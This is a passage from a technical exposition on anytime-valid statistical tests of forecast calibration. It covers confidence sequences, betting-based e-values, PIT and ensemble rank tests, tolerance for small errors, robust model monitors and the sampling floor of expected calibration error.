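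In Howard and colleagues' main example, each epoch is twice as long as the last, and the k-th epoch gets a share of the risk budget proportional to 1/k^1.4. For the coin, the first epoch is flip 1, the second is flips 2 and 3, and the third is flips 4 to 7. The 10,000th flip falls in the 14th epoch, which gets 0.8% of the budget, a risk of 0.04%. A pair of lines with that risk allows the count to be off by about 207 heads in either direction at that flip. Each line is tightest in the middle of its epoch, measured on a logarithmic scale, and only 1.5% looser at the ends.

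A smooth curve just above all the lines gives a single formula. For the average of t observations, the half-width is

1.7 · √((ln ln(2t) + 0.72 ln(10.4/α))/t)

The formula applies to 1-sub-Gaussian observations. If X is an observation's deviation from its mean, this means that for every λ the average of exp(λX) is at most e^(λ²/2), its value for a standard normal variable. For yes-or-no outcomes the limit is e^(λ²/8), which corresponds to a standard deviation of ½, so the tester can halve the width. At 10,000 flips and α = 5%, the halved width is 2.1 percentage points, or ±211 heads.

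The iterated logarithm again comes from counting stretches on a logarithmic scale. The current share is roughly a power of 1/ln t, and the boundary depends on the logarithm of that share. *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm* (Balsubramani, 2026) attributes the iterated logarithm to spreading a finite budget over infinitely many timescales. It treats dividing the budget as a game against an opponent who chooses when the record strays. The solution gives the same limit as the integral test, with a critical value of a = 3.

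For a coin, the closed formula wastes much of its budget on the early flips. Before the 15th flip the band is wider than 50 points, so even an unbroken run of heads passes, yet the first three epochs take up 51% of the budget and cover only seven flips. The tester could start the first epoch at flip 100, but this would narrow the band at 10,000 flips only from 211 heads to 200, because the boundary depends on the budget only through a logarithm.

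The formula is also slightly looser in the long run than it needs to be. The coefficient of v ln ln v under the square root is about 2.9, whereas the law of the iterated logarithm requires only 2. Shorter epochs and more slowly shrinking shares bring the coefficient closer to 2, but they also increase the constant term. If each epoch is 1.1 times as long as the last and the shares shrink like 1/k^1.1, the coefficient falls to 2.2, but the band at 10,000 flips widens to about 236 heads. This band would become narrower than the original only after more than 10^3000 flips.

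*Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (2026) reaches the exact constant of 2 with a set of bets that becomes finer as data accumulate. The method uses a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of steps per observation. It is designed for independent draws from one distribution, whose values may be unbounded, so it is more useful for estimating means than for checking forecasts that change from day to day.

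### Choosing between the bands

The table shows the half-width of each band for the coin forecaster, in percentage points, with α = 5%.

| Flips | One planned look | Straight line, tuned to 10,000 flips | Normal mixture, ρ = 300 | Stitched formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.8 | cannot reject | 44 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 2.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| 10 billion | 0.00098 | 0.68 | 0.0023 | 0.0022 |

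The straight line is the narrowest of the three anytime-valid bands at the flip it was tuned for, and the widest far from it. The stitched formula is never the narrowest at moderate numbers of flips, but it stays fairly narrow at any number. With ρ = 300, the normal mixture is narrower than the stitched formula from about 750 flips to about 1.5 billion, although its width grows faster.

Part of the stitched formula's width comes from approximations used to keep it simple. Howard and colleagues also describe a discrete mixture, which averages over a list of bet sizes, with weights chosen to give the iterated-logarithm rate, and computes the boundary numerically. This boundary is at most twice as wide as ordinary fixed-time intervals over five orders of magnitude. A normal mixture tuned to v = 300 is still narrower than the discrete mixture over about three orders of magnitude.

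For this reason the authors often prefer the normal mixture in practice and recommend the stitched formula only when a closed form is vital. They note that an experiment's longest feasible duration is rarely more than 100 times its shortest; many online experiments run for at least a week, and very few run for more than 100 weeks. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) also describes iterated-logarithm rates as mostly of theoretical interest, because bands with these rates tend to be looser at practical sample sizes.

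No band is best at every sample size. In the sub-Gaussian setting, Howard and colleagues prove that an exact mixture boundary can't be improved without further assumptions. Some process that satisfies the conditions will cross it with probability as close to α as one likes, so lowering the boundary everywhere would break the guarantee. There are infinitely many such boundaries, and they differ only in where they are tight. A tester who wants a narrower band late in the stream has to accept a wider one earlier. The choice of ρ determines when the test is most sensitive, and the tester must make it before seeing the record.

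A distant time limit lowers the tolerance only slightly. Howard and colleagues choose the shape of the boundary first, then calculate a limit on the risk up to some final value of v. One of their examples, applied on both sides at a total risk of 5%, is valid until v reaches 10^20. For the coin forecaster it allows 202 heads at the 10,000th flip, nine fewer than the formula that is valid forever.

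### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

The bands so far use the variance of a fair coin flip for every forecast. They remain valid for other honest forecasts but can be very wide. For the earlier example of 10,000 forecasts of 1%, the stitched formula accepts up to 311 events, about three times the expected 100.

A tester can correct the tolerance by replacing n/4 with the announced variance V_n, which is 99 in this example, but can't simply put V_n into the normal mixture. The errors of a 1% forecast are lopsided, with −0.01 on most occasions and +0.99 on a few. With λ = 1, the average of exp(λ(y_t − p_t)) is 1.0071, which exceeds the 1.0050 allowed by the normal formula. The product then grows by about 0.2% per forecast on average, so it isn't a supermartingale and Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

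Since forecast errors never exceed 1, the tester can restore the inequality by replacing λ²/2 with λ²/(2(1 − λ/3)), where λ is now less than 3. The extra factor is close to 1 for small bets, which determine the boundary when V_n is large. When V_n is small, it protects against the occasional large error. Stitching works as before, with an additional term that grows only like ln ln V_n. For the 10,000 forecasts of 1%, the band becomes about ±43 events, a little over twice the allowance for a single planned look.

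Howard and colleagues simulated 1,000 sequences of 100,000 yes-or-no outcomes with a probability of 1% and compared several 95% bands for the mean. The band that assumes the variance of a coin flip was far too wide. A normal-mixture band that used the estimated variance without correction was too narrow and produced too many false alarms. A band with the proper correction controlled false alarms and was only slightly wider in large samples. When the probability was 50%, all the bands kept false alarms within the 5% limit.

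The properly corrected band in the simulation used observed errors instead of an assumed variance. It adds up the squared differences between each outcome and a prediction made beforehand. Any prediction is allowed, and in a calibration test the natural choice is the forecast itself, which gives the sum of squared errors A_n². The closed-form version has a half-width, in events, of

1.7 · √(A_n² · (ln ln(2A_n²) + 3.8)) + 3.4 ln ln(2A_n²) + 13

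at a 95% level, once A_n² is at least 1. For the 1% forecasts it comes to about 58 events if the forecaster is honest, and for the coin to about 228 heads.

This band is wider than the one based on V_n, but it also lets the tester estimate how wrong a dishonest forecaster is. V_n is the true variance only if the forecasts are honest. That is enough for a test, because a false alarm can only happen to an honest forecaster, but it isn't enough for that estimate. The band based on observed errors contains the average true probability whatever the forecasts were, so the tester can report, for example, that the forecasts were between one and three points too low on average. This guarantee holds even if the true probabilities change from one event to the next.

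If the true probability is constant, the tester can also keep only the values that lie in every interval so far. The resulting interval is often much narrower and has the same guarantee. If the probability changes, the intervals have different targets and may have no value in common, so for most forecasters the tester should use only the latest interval.

### Giving up part of the guarantee

Exponential inequalities make the bands wider than the normal approximation would. Waudby-Smith and colleagues define asymptotic confidence sequences, which use the normal approximation at all times at once. The width of such a band, divided by the width of some exactly valid confidence sequence, must almost surely approach 1 as the data accumulate. Their main example is Robbins's normal mixture with an estimated variance, which requires only independent observations from one distribution with a finite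 absolute moment of some order above 2. They also extend the approach to dependent data with changing means.

In return, the tester gives up any guarantee for a finite record. The band that produced too many false alarms for 1% events in the simulation has nearly this form. Asymptotic bands are useful mainly because they work for data without known limits, such as the estimates in medical studies where no exact method exists. Forecast errors always lie between −1 and 1, so a calibration tester rarely needs an asymptotic band.

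Another concession is to end the guarantee at a fixed time. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) constructs bands that are valid only from observation m to observation Δm. The simplest is a constant number of standard deviations wide. If the tester watches the coin forecaster from flip 10,000 to flip 100,000, so that Δ = 10, the constant is about 2.8. The normal mixture with ρ = 300 is 3.0 standard deviations wide at the start of this stretch and 3.2 at the end.

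Another of their bands lets the number of heads differ from the expected number by the same amount throughout. Over the same stretch, that amount would be about 354 heads, which is seven standard deviations at the start but only 2.24 at the end. These two shapes are continuous versions of rules that Pocock in 1977 and O'Brien and Fleming in 1979 devised for medical trials with a limited number of planned looks at the data. A trial with a few planned looks has slightly more power, according to Mathis and Waudby-Smith, while continuous monitoring finds an effect sooner on average.

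Confidence horizons are also asymptotic, so the risk approaches α only as m grows. In simulations, the approximation became good around m = 100 for a skewed distribution and sooner for more symmetric ones. With the kind of dependence forecasts have, the average variance V_n/n must also converge to a positive constant. Coin flips meet this condition, but it fails if a forecaster's questions get steadily easier and the forecasts approach 0% or 100%.

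Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, keep the exact guarantee but lose sharpness outside a chosen period. For sub-Gaussian data, their band is a constant number of standard deviations wide between two sample sizes and continues as a straight line on either side. The constant grows with the iterated logarithm of the ratio of the two sample sizes, so even a very long period widens the band only slightly. If the stream outlasts the period, the test is less sensitive than it could be, but the limit on its chance of failing an honest forecaster still holds.

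### How long it takes to catch a biased forecaster

With a wider band, forecasters who are wrong also take longer to fail. Suppose the coin lands heads 51% of the time and the forecaster keeps saying 50%. On average the share of heads is one percentage point above the forecast, so it reaches the edge of the band when the half-width has shrunk to one point. This takes about 23,700 flips with the normal mixture at ρ = 300 and about 45,000 with the stitched formula. By then the forecaster has at least an even chance of having failed. A single test gives the same chance after only 9,600 flips, but the tester has to decide in advance to test at that flip.

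For an error of 0.1 points instead of one point, these figures rise to about 3.5 million and 4.8 million flips. Dividing the error by ten multiplies the number of flips by 147 for the normal mixture and by 105 for the stitched formula. Even a single planned look would take 100 times as many flips, and the rest of the increase occurs because the bands grow wider in standard deviations.

For independent observations with a constant bias δ, Shin and colleagues prove that a test with an iterated-logarithm boundary needs an average number of observations of at most the order of

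(ln ln(1/δ) + ln(1/α))/δ²

Each of the two terms in the numerator has a matching lower limit. The limit for ln(1/α) goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a general version for tests that are certain to catch the bias eventually and have a false-alarm risk of at most α over all time. The average wait is at least ln(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence from one observation. For a 51% coin tested against a fair one, the divergence is about 0.0002 per flip, so any such test with a 5% false-alarm risk needs at least about 15,000 flips on average to catch the forecaster.

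A tester who cares about only one size of error can come close to this limit. The straight line with λ = 0.04, drawn on both sides, is suited to detecting an error of one percentage point, and the average record of the 51% coin reaches it after about 18,400 flips. But the allowance never falls below half a point, so the test may never detect errors smaller than that.

The ln ln(1/δ) term is the cost of catching errors of every size. Roger Farrell proved in 1964 that it can't be avoided, for a broad class of distributions that includes coin flips. In the form that Shin and colleagues give, a test of a fair coin with a lifetime false-alarm risk of α has an average wait of at least roughly

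(1 − α) · ln ln(1/δ)/(2δ²)

for some biases δ as close to zero as one likes. The restriction to some biases is necessary, because a tester can always reserve part of the budget for one particular δ and catch that bias without the extra cost.

Agrawal and colleagues show that a tester can't do this for many biases at once. They consider a sequence of biases that shrinks exponentially towards zero, and prove that all but an increasingly sparse set of them require a wait of at least the order that Farrell found. Their result doesn't require a particular family of distributions, but it does assume independent observations from a single distribution, as with a coin whose bias never changes.

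## Testing forecasts by betting against them

The bands on S_n come from the wealth of an imaginary bettor. A tester can instead track that wealth directly and reject the forecaster if it grows large.

Betting can also expose errors that do not show up in S_n. Suppose a forecaster says 90% for events whose true probability is 80% and, equally often, 10% for events whose true probability is 20%. The errors cancel on average, so S_n does not tend to rise or fall. A bettor can still profit by betting against the first kind of event and on the second.

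### Betting at the forecaster's odds

A forecast of p_t amounts to a price list. A ticket that pays 1 if the event happens costs p_t, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't happen costs 1 − p_t. Before the outcome, the bettor settles on a rival probability q_t, spends that share of current wealth on the first kind of ticket and spends the rest on the second. The outcome then multiplies the bettor's wealth by

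q_t/p_t if the event happens, or (1 − q_t)/(1 − p_t) if it does not.

This factor is the probability that the rival gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability that the forecaster gave to it. If the forecaster is honest, the event happens with probability p_t, and the average factor is

p_t · q_t/p_t + (1 − p_t) · (1 − q_t)/(1 − p_t) = q_t + (1 − q_t) = 1

whatever q_t is. Statisticians call such a factor an e-value, with "e" for expectation. In general, an e-value is a non-negative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested hypothesis is true. The idea has been in use for most of a century, but the name is only about five years old, according to Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*.

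A bettor who starts with 1 and reinvests everything has wealth equal to the product of the factors so far. If the forecaster is honest, Ville's inequality gives this wealth at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester rejects the forecaster if it does. The wealth is also an e-process, so for an honest forecaster its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the tester decides to stop.

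Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain every day and a bettor thinks the chance is 80%. Each wet day multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.2/0.1, or 2.

| Day | Outcome | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | wet | 0.89 |
| 2 | wet | 0.79 |
| 3 | dry | 1.58 |
| 4 | wet | 1.40 |
| 5 | wet | 1.25 |
| 6 | wet | 1.11 |
| 7 | dry | 2.22 |
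| 8 | wet | 1.97 |
| 9 | wet | 1.75 |
| 10 | wet | 1.56 |

The bettor expected eight wet days out of ten, but that result raises the bettor's wealth by only 56%, because ten days are too few to tell an 80% chance of rain from a 90% chance. With nine wet days and one dry day, the bettor's wealth would have fallen by 31%.

Henzi, Puke and colleagues (2022), in *A safe Hosmer-Lemeshow test*, point out that the same bet can be written in terms of the forecast error. With the signs used here, the factor is

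1 + λ(y_t − p_t), where λ = (q_t − p_t)/(p_t(1 − p_t))

The stake λ must lie between −1/(1 − p_t) and 1/p_t, or the bettor could go into debt. Practically every e-value for a single forecast has this form, so choosing a rival probability covers all the options.

### How long a wrong forecaster lasts

Because wealth multiplies, its long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of the factor. If the true chance of rain is 80%, the average in the example is

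0.8 · ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.0444

per day. The logarithm of the wealth has to reach ln 20, or 3.00, which takes about 3.00/0.0444 = 67 days. If the truth is 85% and the bettor knows it, the growth rate falls to 0.0122 and the wait rises to about 245 days. Halving the error roughly quadruples the wait.

The average wait is at least 67 days, because the wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it. The wait varies widely between records, with a standard deviation of about 60 days. A single test planned for day 35 would have an even chance of rejecting this forecaster.

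The growth rate is highest when q_t is the true probability, and then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast. For a small error δ, the divergence is about δ²/(2p(1 − p)), so errors of the same size are easier to detect near 0% and 100%. The next table shows how many events it takes for the wealth to reach 20 if the share of events that happen matches the true probability. In the last column, the bettor has to learn q_t from the outcomes, by a method explained below.

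| Forecast | Truth | Bettor knows the truth | Bettor learns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 80% | 67 | 120 |
| 90% | 85% | 245 | 510 |
| 90% | 89% | 5,500 | 14,900 |
| 50% | 51% | 15,000 | 40,400 |
| 50% | 50.5% | 60,000 | 176,000 |
| 1% | 2% | 770 | 2,000 |

A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens the wait relatively little, because the wait grows only with ln(1/α). Cutting α from 5% to 0.1% multiplies the waits in the third column by 2.3.

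Maximising the expected wealth itself would be a mistake. If the forecast probability of rain is 90% and the true probability is 80%, a bettor who puts everything on dry weather doubles their money on average each day. But they have an 80% chance of losing it all on the first day and being unable to bet again.

If the forecaster is honest, a bettor who keeps betting as if the chance were 80% loses about 3.6% of the money on a typical day, and after 100 days has about 0.03 left from a starting stake of 1. The average over all possible records is still 1, because the bettor gets rich on a few records where the forecaster is very unlucky, and these records are the test's false alarms.

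The exponential bets behind the straight line and the normal mixture are slower. They use the variance of a fair coin flip for every forecast, so their best possible growth rate is 2δ² at any forecast level. They need 150 events instead of 67 when the forecast is 90% and the truth is 80%, and about 15,000 instead of 770 when the forecast is 1% and the truth is 2%.

Durand and Wintenberger (2025), in *Power comparison of sequential testing by betting procedures*, compare the two kinds of bet when the errors shrink over time. They show that exponential bets can fail to reject a forecaster whose average error shrinks like 1/√n, even if the record never ends. For bets of the form 1 + λ(y − p), the corresponding threshold is 1/n. Someone who forecasts badly for a while and honestly ever after has an average error of order 1/n, so a forecaster who improves soon enough may never fail the test.

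### Learning what to bet

The tester rarely knows the true probability, so q_t has to be estimated from the past record. The bettor can choose q_t in any way, as long as they do so before seeing the outcome. The limit on false alarms holds even if the choice is poor, but a poor choice makes a bad forecaster harder to detect.

Overestimating the forecaster's error can greatly slow the test. Suppose the forecast is 90% and the bettor bets as if the true probability were 80%. If it is actually 85%, the wait rises from 245 events to about 780. If it is 86%, the bettor's wealth shrinks in the long run, even though the forecaster is four points off and the bettor is betting in the right direction, because the stakes are too large for an error of that size.

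The simplest way to learn is Laplace's rule, which sets q_t to (r + 1)/(n + 2) after r events in n trials, like the honest forecasts for the coin with a hidden bias. If the forecaster always states the same probability, betting by this rule produces exactly the same wealth as dividing the initial money evenly among all fixed values of q between 0 and 1. The rule therefore resembles the normal mixture and has a similar disadvantage. The learner's log-wealth is lower than that of a bettor who knew the final frequency from the start, by an amount that grows like half of ln n.

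Against the coin forecaster, the wealth after r heads in n flips is

2^n / ((n + 1) · C(n, r))

where C(n, r) is the number of ways to arrange r heads among n flips. At 10,000 flips this reaches 20 if the number of heads is about 192 away from 5,000. The normal mixture rejects at 152 and the stitched formula at 211. A record at the edge of the fixed-time band, 98 heads off, would have brought even a bettor with the best fixed q in hindsight a wealth of only 6.8.

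When the forecasts vary, the bettor needs a different q for each level of p. Henzi and colleagues estimate how q depends on p by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the forecast rises. To choose q for a new forecast, the method fits the curve twice, once as if the event had happened and once as if it had not, and combines the two results. They prove that the ideal version of their test eventually detects essentially any miscalibration, even if the true frequency sometimes falls as the forecast rises.

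The test is for a fixed sample with no natural order, such as 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan in 2005. A tester could try different orders until the bettor made a large profit, so the ideal test averages over all of them. That is impossible in practice, so the usable version learns the curve from one random part of the sample, bets on the rest, and averages over several such splits. In simulations with calibrated forecasts, it rejected at most 1% of the time at a nominal level of 5%. It was less powerful than the classical Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which compares forecasts and outcomes in groups. A version given the true probabilities had similar power to the classical test, so most of the loss of power came from having to learn q. A stream of forecasts already has an order, and the bettor can use each outcome to settle the current bet and improve the next.

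One contrary outcome is enough to reject a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. If an event happens after a forecast of 0%, the factor q_t/0 is infinite for any q_t above zero. A forecaster who rounds 99.7% up to 100% will fail this way after about 330 such forecasts on average. A bettor who sets q_t to 0 or 1 and is wrong loses all their wealth, and under the conventions in Ramdas and Wang even an infinite payoff later can't restore it. Henzi and colleagues prevent this by adding half an artificial event to each observed frequency, which keeps q strictly between 0 and 1.

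Betting can also test which of two forecasters is better. *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) constructs e-values for comparing two series of probabilities for the same events. The winner may still be miscalibrated, because sharper forecasts, those closer to 0% or 100%, can score better despite a bias.

### Forecasts of whole distributions

Many forecasts give probabilities for a range of values, such as possible temperatures tomorrow, instead of for a single event. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) converts each outcome to the probability the forecast gave to values at or below it. If the forecast gave a 90% chance to temperatures up to 21 degrees and the temperature was 21, the result is 0.9. This number, called the probability integral transform (PIT), is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and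 1 when the forecast is continuous and correct.

If the PIT values pile up near 1, the outcomes tend to be higher than forecast. If they pile up at both ends, the forecast distributions are too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the distributions are too wide.

To bet against uniform PIT values, the tester chooses a probability density f on the interval from 0 to 1 and multiplies the wealth by f(z) when the value z occurs. The area under every density is 1, so the average factor is 1 if z is uniform. For example, a tester betting on high outcomes can choose f(z) = 2z, which multiplies the wealth by 1.8 at z = 0.9 but by 0.2 at z = 0.1. Arnold and colleagues fit f to the past PIT values and update it after every outcome. One version uses the beta family, whose two parameters can produce all the shapes described above, and starts betting after ten outcomes. The other uses kernel density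 estimation, which smooths the past values without assuming a particular shape.

One simulation drew outcomes from a standard normal distribution and tested forecasts whose mean or variance was wrong by up to 0.5, with 360 forecasts per run. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard fixed-sample test of uniformity, was better than the bets at detecting a biased mean but less sensitive to a wrong variance than both versions of the betting test. Overall, the bets matched the classical tests only if the tester rejected the forecasts whenever the wealth had passed 20 at any time. The bets rejected less often than the classical tests if the tester looked only at the final wealth.

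Dishonest forecasts can still have uniform PIT values. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who knows the correct normal distribution but each time averages it with a copy shifted up or down by 1, choosing the direction at random. Every forecast is wrong, yet the PIT values are independent and uniform, so no bet on the PIT values alone can make money.

The main test on real data used forecasts for 22 weather stations in Germany. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts produced the raw forecasts as ensembles of 50 simulations with slightly different starting conditions. Arnold and colleagues corrected these statistically with data up to 2008, then tested them on about five years of later data, using the first year only to learn the density.

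How the wealth changed over time was often more informative than its final value. For 24-hour temperature forecasts on Helgoland, the wealth usually rose in the first half of each year but not in the second. Temperatures from January to June tended to be higher than forecast. The statistical correction had separate parameters for April to September and October to March, so it couldn't capture this pattern.

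For 24-hour wind forecasts in Schwerin, the bettor's wealth passed 10 million at the end of 2011 and then fell almost to zero. The forecasts were biased throughout, but the bias changed direction, and the bettor kept losing on a density learned from the earlier errors. Over the full period the two biases nearly cancelled, and the PIT values looked close to uniform. The tester may still reject calibration because of the peak, since calibrated forecasts have at most a 1 in 10 million chance of ever producing a wealth of 10 million. A fall in wealth after a rise can therefore come from a new bias rather than from better forecasts.

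For 48-hour precipitation forecasts in Mannheim, by contrast, the wealth grew steadily to about 100,000, because the forecast distributions were too narrow throughout.

The method extends to forecasts for many places at once. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger, 2023) reduces each ensemble member and the actual weather to one number, such as the average wind speed over a region. If the forecast is calibrated, the actual value is equally likely to take any rank among the members' values. With 20 members there are 21 possible ranks, and a bet pays 21 times the probability the bettor gave to the rank that occurs.

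### Forecasts more than one step ahead

When forecasts overlap, as Friday's forecasts for Saturday and Sunday do, multiplying all the factors together is not valid. Once Saturday's outcome is known, a bet on Sunday can have an average factor above 1 even if the forecast was honest.

Arnold and colleagues divide the forecasts into interleaved series. With a horizon of three days, the first series contains days 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second contains days 2, 5, 8 and so on, and the third contains the remaining days. Within each series, every outcome is known before the next forecast. A separate bettor bets on each series, and the tester averages the bettors' wealth.

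If the sample size is fixed in advance, this average is an ordinary e-value. It isn't valid at every stopping time, because a tester who stops today may be using information that the forecaster didn't have when making some of the forecasts whose outcomes are still unknown. When forecasts are made h steps ahead, a tester who decides to stop must also count the next h − 1 outcomes.

To reject at the first crossing instead, the tester needs a higher threshold. Arnold and colleagues record each bettor's highest wealth so far and average these peaks. The test rejects when the average reaches

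e · ln(h)/α

where e is 2.718 and h is at least 2. At α = 5%, the threshold is about 60 for a horizon of three and 135 for a horizon of twelve, compared with 20 for one-step forecasts. The factor e · ln(h) comes from a general rule for combining p-values whatever their dependence. The reciprocal of each peak is a p-value, and the harmonic mean of h p-values is again a p-value after multiplication by e · ln(h).

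An alternative is to count only the wealth that would remain if the bets still open turned out as badly as possible. This produces an e-process, but if one of those bets could lose nearly everything, the remaining wealth is close to zero and the test has little power.

At long horizons, dividing the forecasts into series reduces the test's power more than the higher threshold does. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* tests monthly forecasts for the United States, the Euro Area and Switzerland at horizons of up to 12 months. The Euro Area record has only 175 forecasts, so each of the twelve series at the 12-month horizon has at most 15. In the version of the test for ensembles, the bettor spends the first ten of these learning.

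Even so, the tests showed when models failed. Simple models, such as one that predicts no change in inflation, were generally well calibrated. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which are more elaborate, gave distributions that were too narrow. They failed mostly in periods of upheaval, including the global financial crisis in the United States and the post-pandemic rise in inflation in the Euro Area.

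### Permitting a small error

A test that eventually catches every error will also reject forecasters who are accurate enough for practical use. If a forecaster says 50% for events whose true probability is 50.5%, a well-informed bettor reaches a wealth of 20 after roughly 60,000 forecasts. Few users would care about an error of half a percentage point, but an automated system can make enough forecasts in a day for the test to detect it.

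The tester can instead test whether each forecast is within ε of the true probability. To look for forecasts that are too low, the bettor multiplies the wealth by

1 + λ(y_t − p_t − ε)

with λ between 0 and 1/(p_t + ε). If the true probability is π_t, the average factor is 1 + λ(π_t − p_t − ε), which is at most 1 as long as π_t is no more than ε above the forecast. The mirror image,

1 + λ(p_t − y_t − ε)

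with λ between 0 and 1/(1 − p_t + ε), looks for forecasts that are too high. The bettor puts half of the initial money into each strategy, and the tester rejects when the total reaches 1/α.

The first bet is the same as an ordinary bet against a forecaster who had said p_t + ε, so the money's growth rate depends on the distance from the true probability to the edge of the permitted range. The waiting times below assume forecasts of 50%, α = 5%, and a stake suited to the true probability. The successful half of the money has to grow 40-fold, because the other half is usually worth almost nothing by then.

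| Truth | No permitted error | ε = 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 74,000 | at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting |
| 52% | 4,600 | 18,400 |
| 55% | 740 | 1,150 |

Tolerating errors up to ε barely delays the detection of large errors, but errors just beyond ε can take arbitrarily long to detect. The tester should therefore set ε below the smallest error that would matter, leaving enough of a gap for the test to detect that error in a reasonable time.

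Leniency also makes forecasts of 0% less dangerous for the forecaster. If the event happens, the bettor's wealth grows by a factor of at most 1/ε, or 100 for a permitted error of one percentage point, and it grows that much only if the bettor staked everything on the event. But a fixed ε of one point also permits a forecast of 1% when the true probability is 2%, which an insurer might consider a serious error. The tester can let ε depend on the forecast, provided the rule for choosing it doesn't use the outcome.

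These bets test every forecast separately. A tester who cares only about the average error can use the exponential wealth with a fixed λ above zero:

exp(λ(S_n − εn) − λ²n/8)

Suppose that, at every n, the first n forecasts have been too low by at most ε on average. Then this quantity never exceeds the wealth of someone making the same exponential bets against the true probabilities, so its chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. It is an e-process but need not be a supermartingale, because it can be expected to grow for a while, for example when a run of low forecasts follows a run of high ones.

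### Forecasters who state ranges

Some forecasters give a range of probabilities to allow for their own error. Engineers do this when they model how an autonomous system will behave, since a model learned from limited data is almost certain to be slightly wrong. In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2026) design monitors that raise an alarm when the real system's probabilities fall outside the stated ranges. A bet against such a model is fair if the factor by which it multiplies the bettor's money averages at most 1 under every probability in those ranges.

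In one example, a robot moves along a row of cells. The model gives each move a 65% to 85% chance of success, and otherwise the robot slips the opposite way. But a wind from the left raises the actual chance of success to 95% for moves to the right and lowers it to 55% for moves to the left. One bet on moves to the right multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The bet is fair because the highest average multiplier under the model is 0.85 · 1.1 + 0.15 · 0.4 = 0.995, which is below 1. In the wind, the bettor's wealth has an average log-growth of 0.045 per move to the right, so it takes about 67 such moves to grow from 1 to 20.

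The best bet uses the true probability as the rival and compares it with the nearest admitted probability, here 85%. It needs about 59 moves. With two possible outcomes, this is the same as the bet with a permitted error, with a forecast of 75% and an ε of 10 points. With more outcomes, the bettor must find the admitted distribution closest to the rival in Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the rival is inside the range, the two are the same, so the bettor stakes nothing. A simpler construction that only rescales the payoffs often keeps betting in such cases and loses money.

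Kurečka and colleagues also prove that for any monitor with a lifetime false-alarm risk of at most α, there is a betting monitor with the same guarantee that raises its first alarm no later. The theorem covers models that have finitely many possible outcomes at each step and specify probability ranges for every possible history, including models that state single probabilities. It doesn't show which bets to use, so the practical difficulty is again learning them.

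How fast a monitor learns depends on the information it uses. In one version of the windy row, the robot tries to go left 90% of the time, and a bettor who knew the wind would raise the alarm after about 130 steps. A monitor that learned separate probabilities for every cell and move took about 2,100 steps, because it had to learn the effect of the same wind separately in each cell. A monitor that used only the probability the model had assigned to each outcome took about 1,200. One that used the robot's position, and so could learn about the wind from all cells at once, took about 350. When the robot tried both directions equally often, moves that the model rated at 75% succeeded 75% of the time overall, so the monitor that used only the stated probabilities had nothing to bet on.

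The paper's new monitor averages the wealth of 300 bettors with randomly chosen strategies. It was compared with earlier designs on 925 combinations of environment, error and model. In every combination where the model was correct, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%. Among the runs in which a bettor who knew the truth raised an alarm within 10,000 steps, the new monitor missed 5.0%, the monitor based on stated probabilities missed 15.8%, and the one that learned each transition separately missed 21.5%.

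## Checking many probability levels and subsets at once

A forecaster can be right on average but wrong at every probability level, for example by saying 90% when the true probability is 80% and, equally often, 10% when it is 20%. Testers therefore often group similar forecasts and compare them with outcomes within each group. But outcomes in every group also vary by chance, so an honest forecaster is more likely to look miscalibrated in at least one of ten groups than in the record as a whole.

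### The sampling floor of expected calibration error

The most common summary of a split record is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by group size. If S(k) is the cumulative error in group k, and there are n forecasts in K groups, then

ECE = (|S(1)| + |S(2)| + … + |S(K)|) / n

The forecaster above has an ECE of about 0.10 in a long record.

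Because of the absolute values, chance errors in different groups add up instead of cancelling. An honest forecaster's S(k) is roughly normal with a standard deviation of √V(k), where V(k) is the accumulated variance of the group. The average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected ECE of an honest forecaster is therefore about

0.80 · (√V(1) + √V(2) + … + √V(K)) / n

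Suppose an honest forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts, 100 at each of the ten levels 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. The typical drift at each level is the square root of V(k). At the 45% level V(k) is 24.75, so the typical drift is 5.0 events. At the 5% level it is 2.2 events. The ten square roots add up to 39.65, which gives an expected ECE of 0.032.

The ECE of an honest record varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 0.008. An honest forecaster would therefore fail a pass mark of 0.02 about 94% of the time. The pass mark has to be about 0.045 for a false-alarm risk of 5% at a single planned check.

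If the groups have similar variances, the expected ECE is close to 0.80 · √(K · V_n)/n, so it grows with the square root of the number of groups. The next table assumes 1,000 honest forecasts spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Groups | Forecasts per group | Expected ECE | Pass mark for a 5% false-alarm risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.023 | 0.036 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.032 | 0.045 |
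| 20 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.058 |
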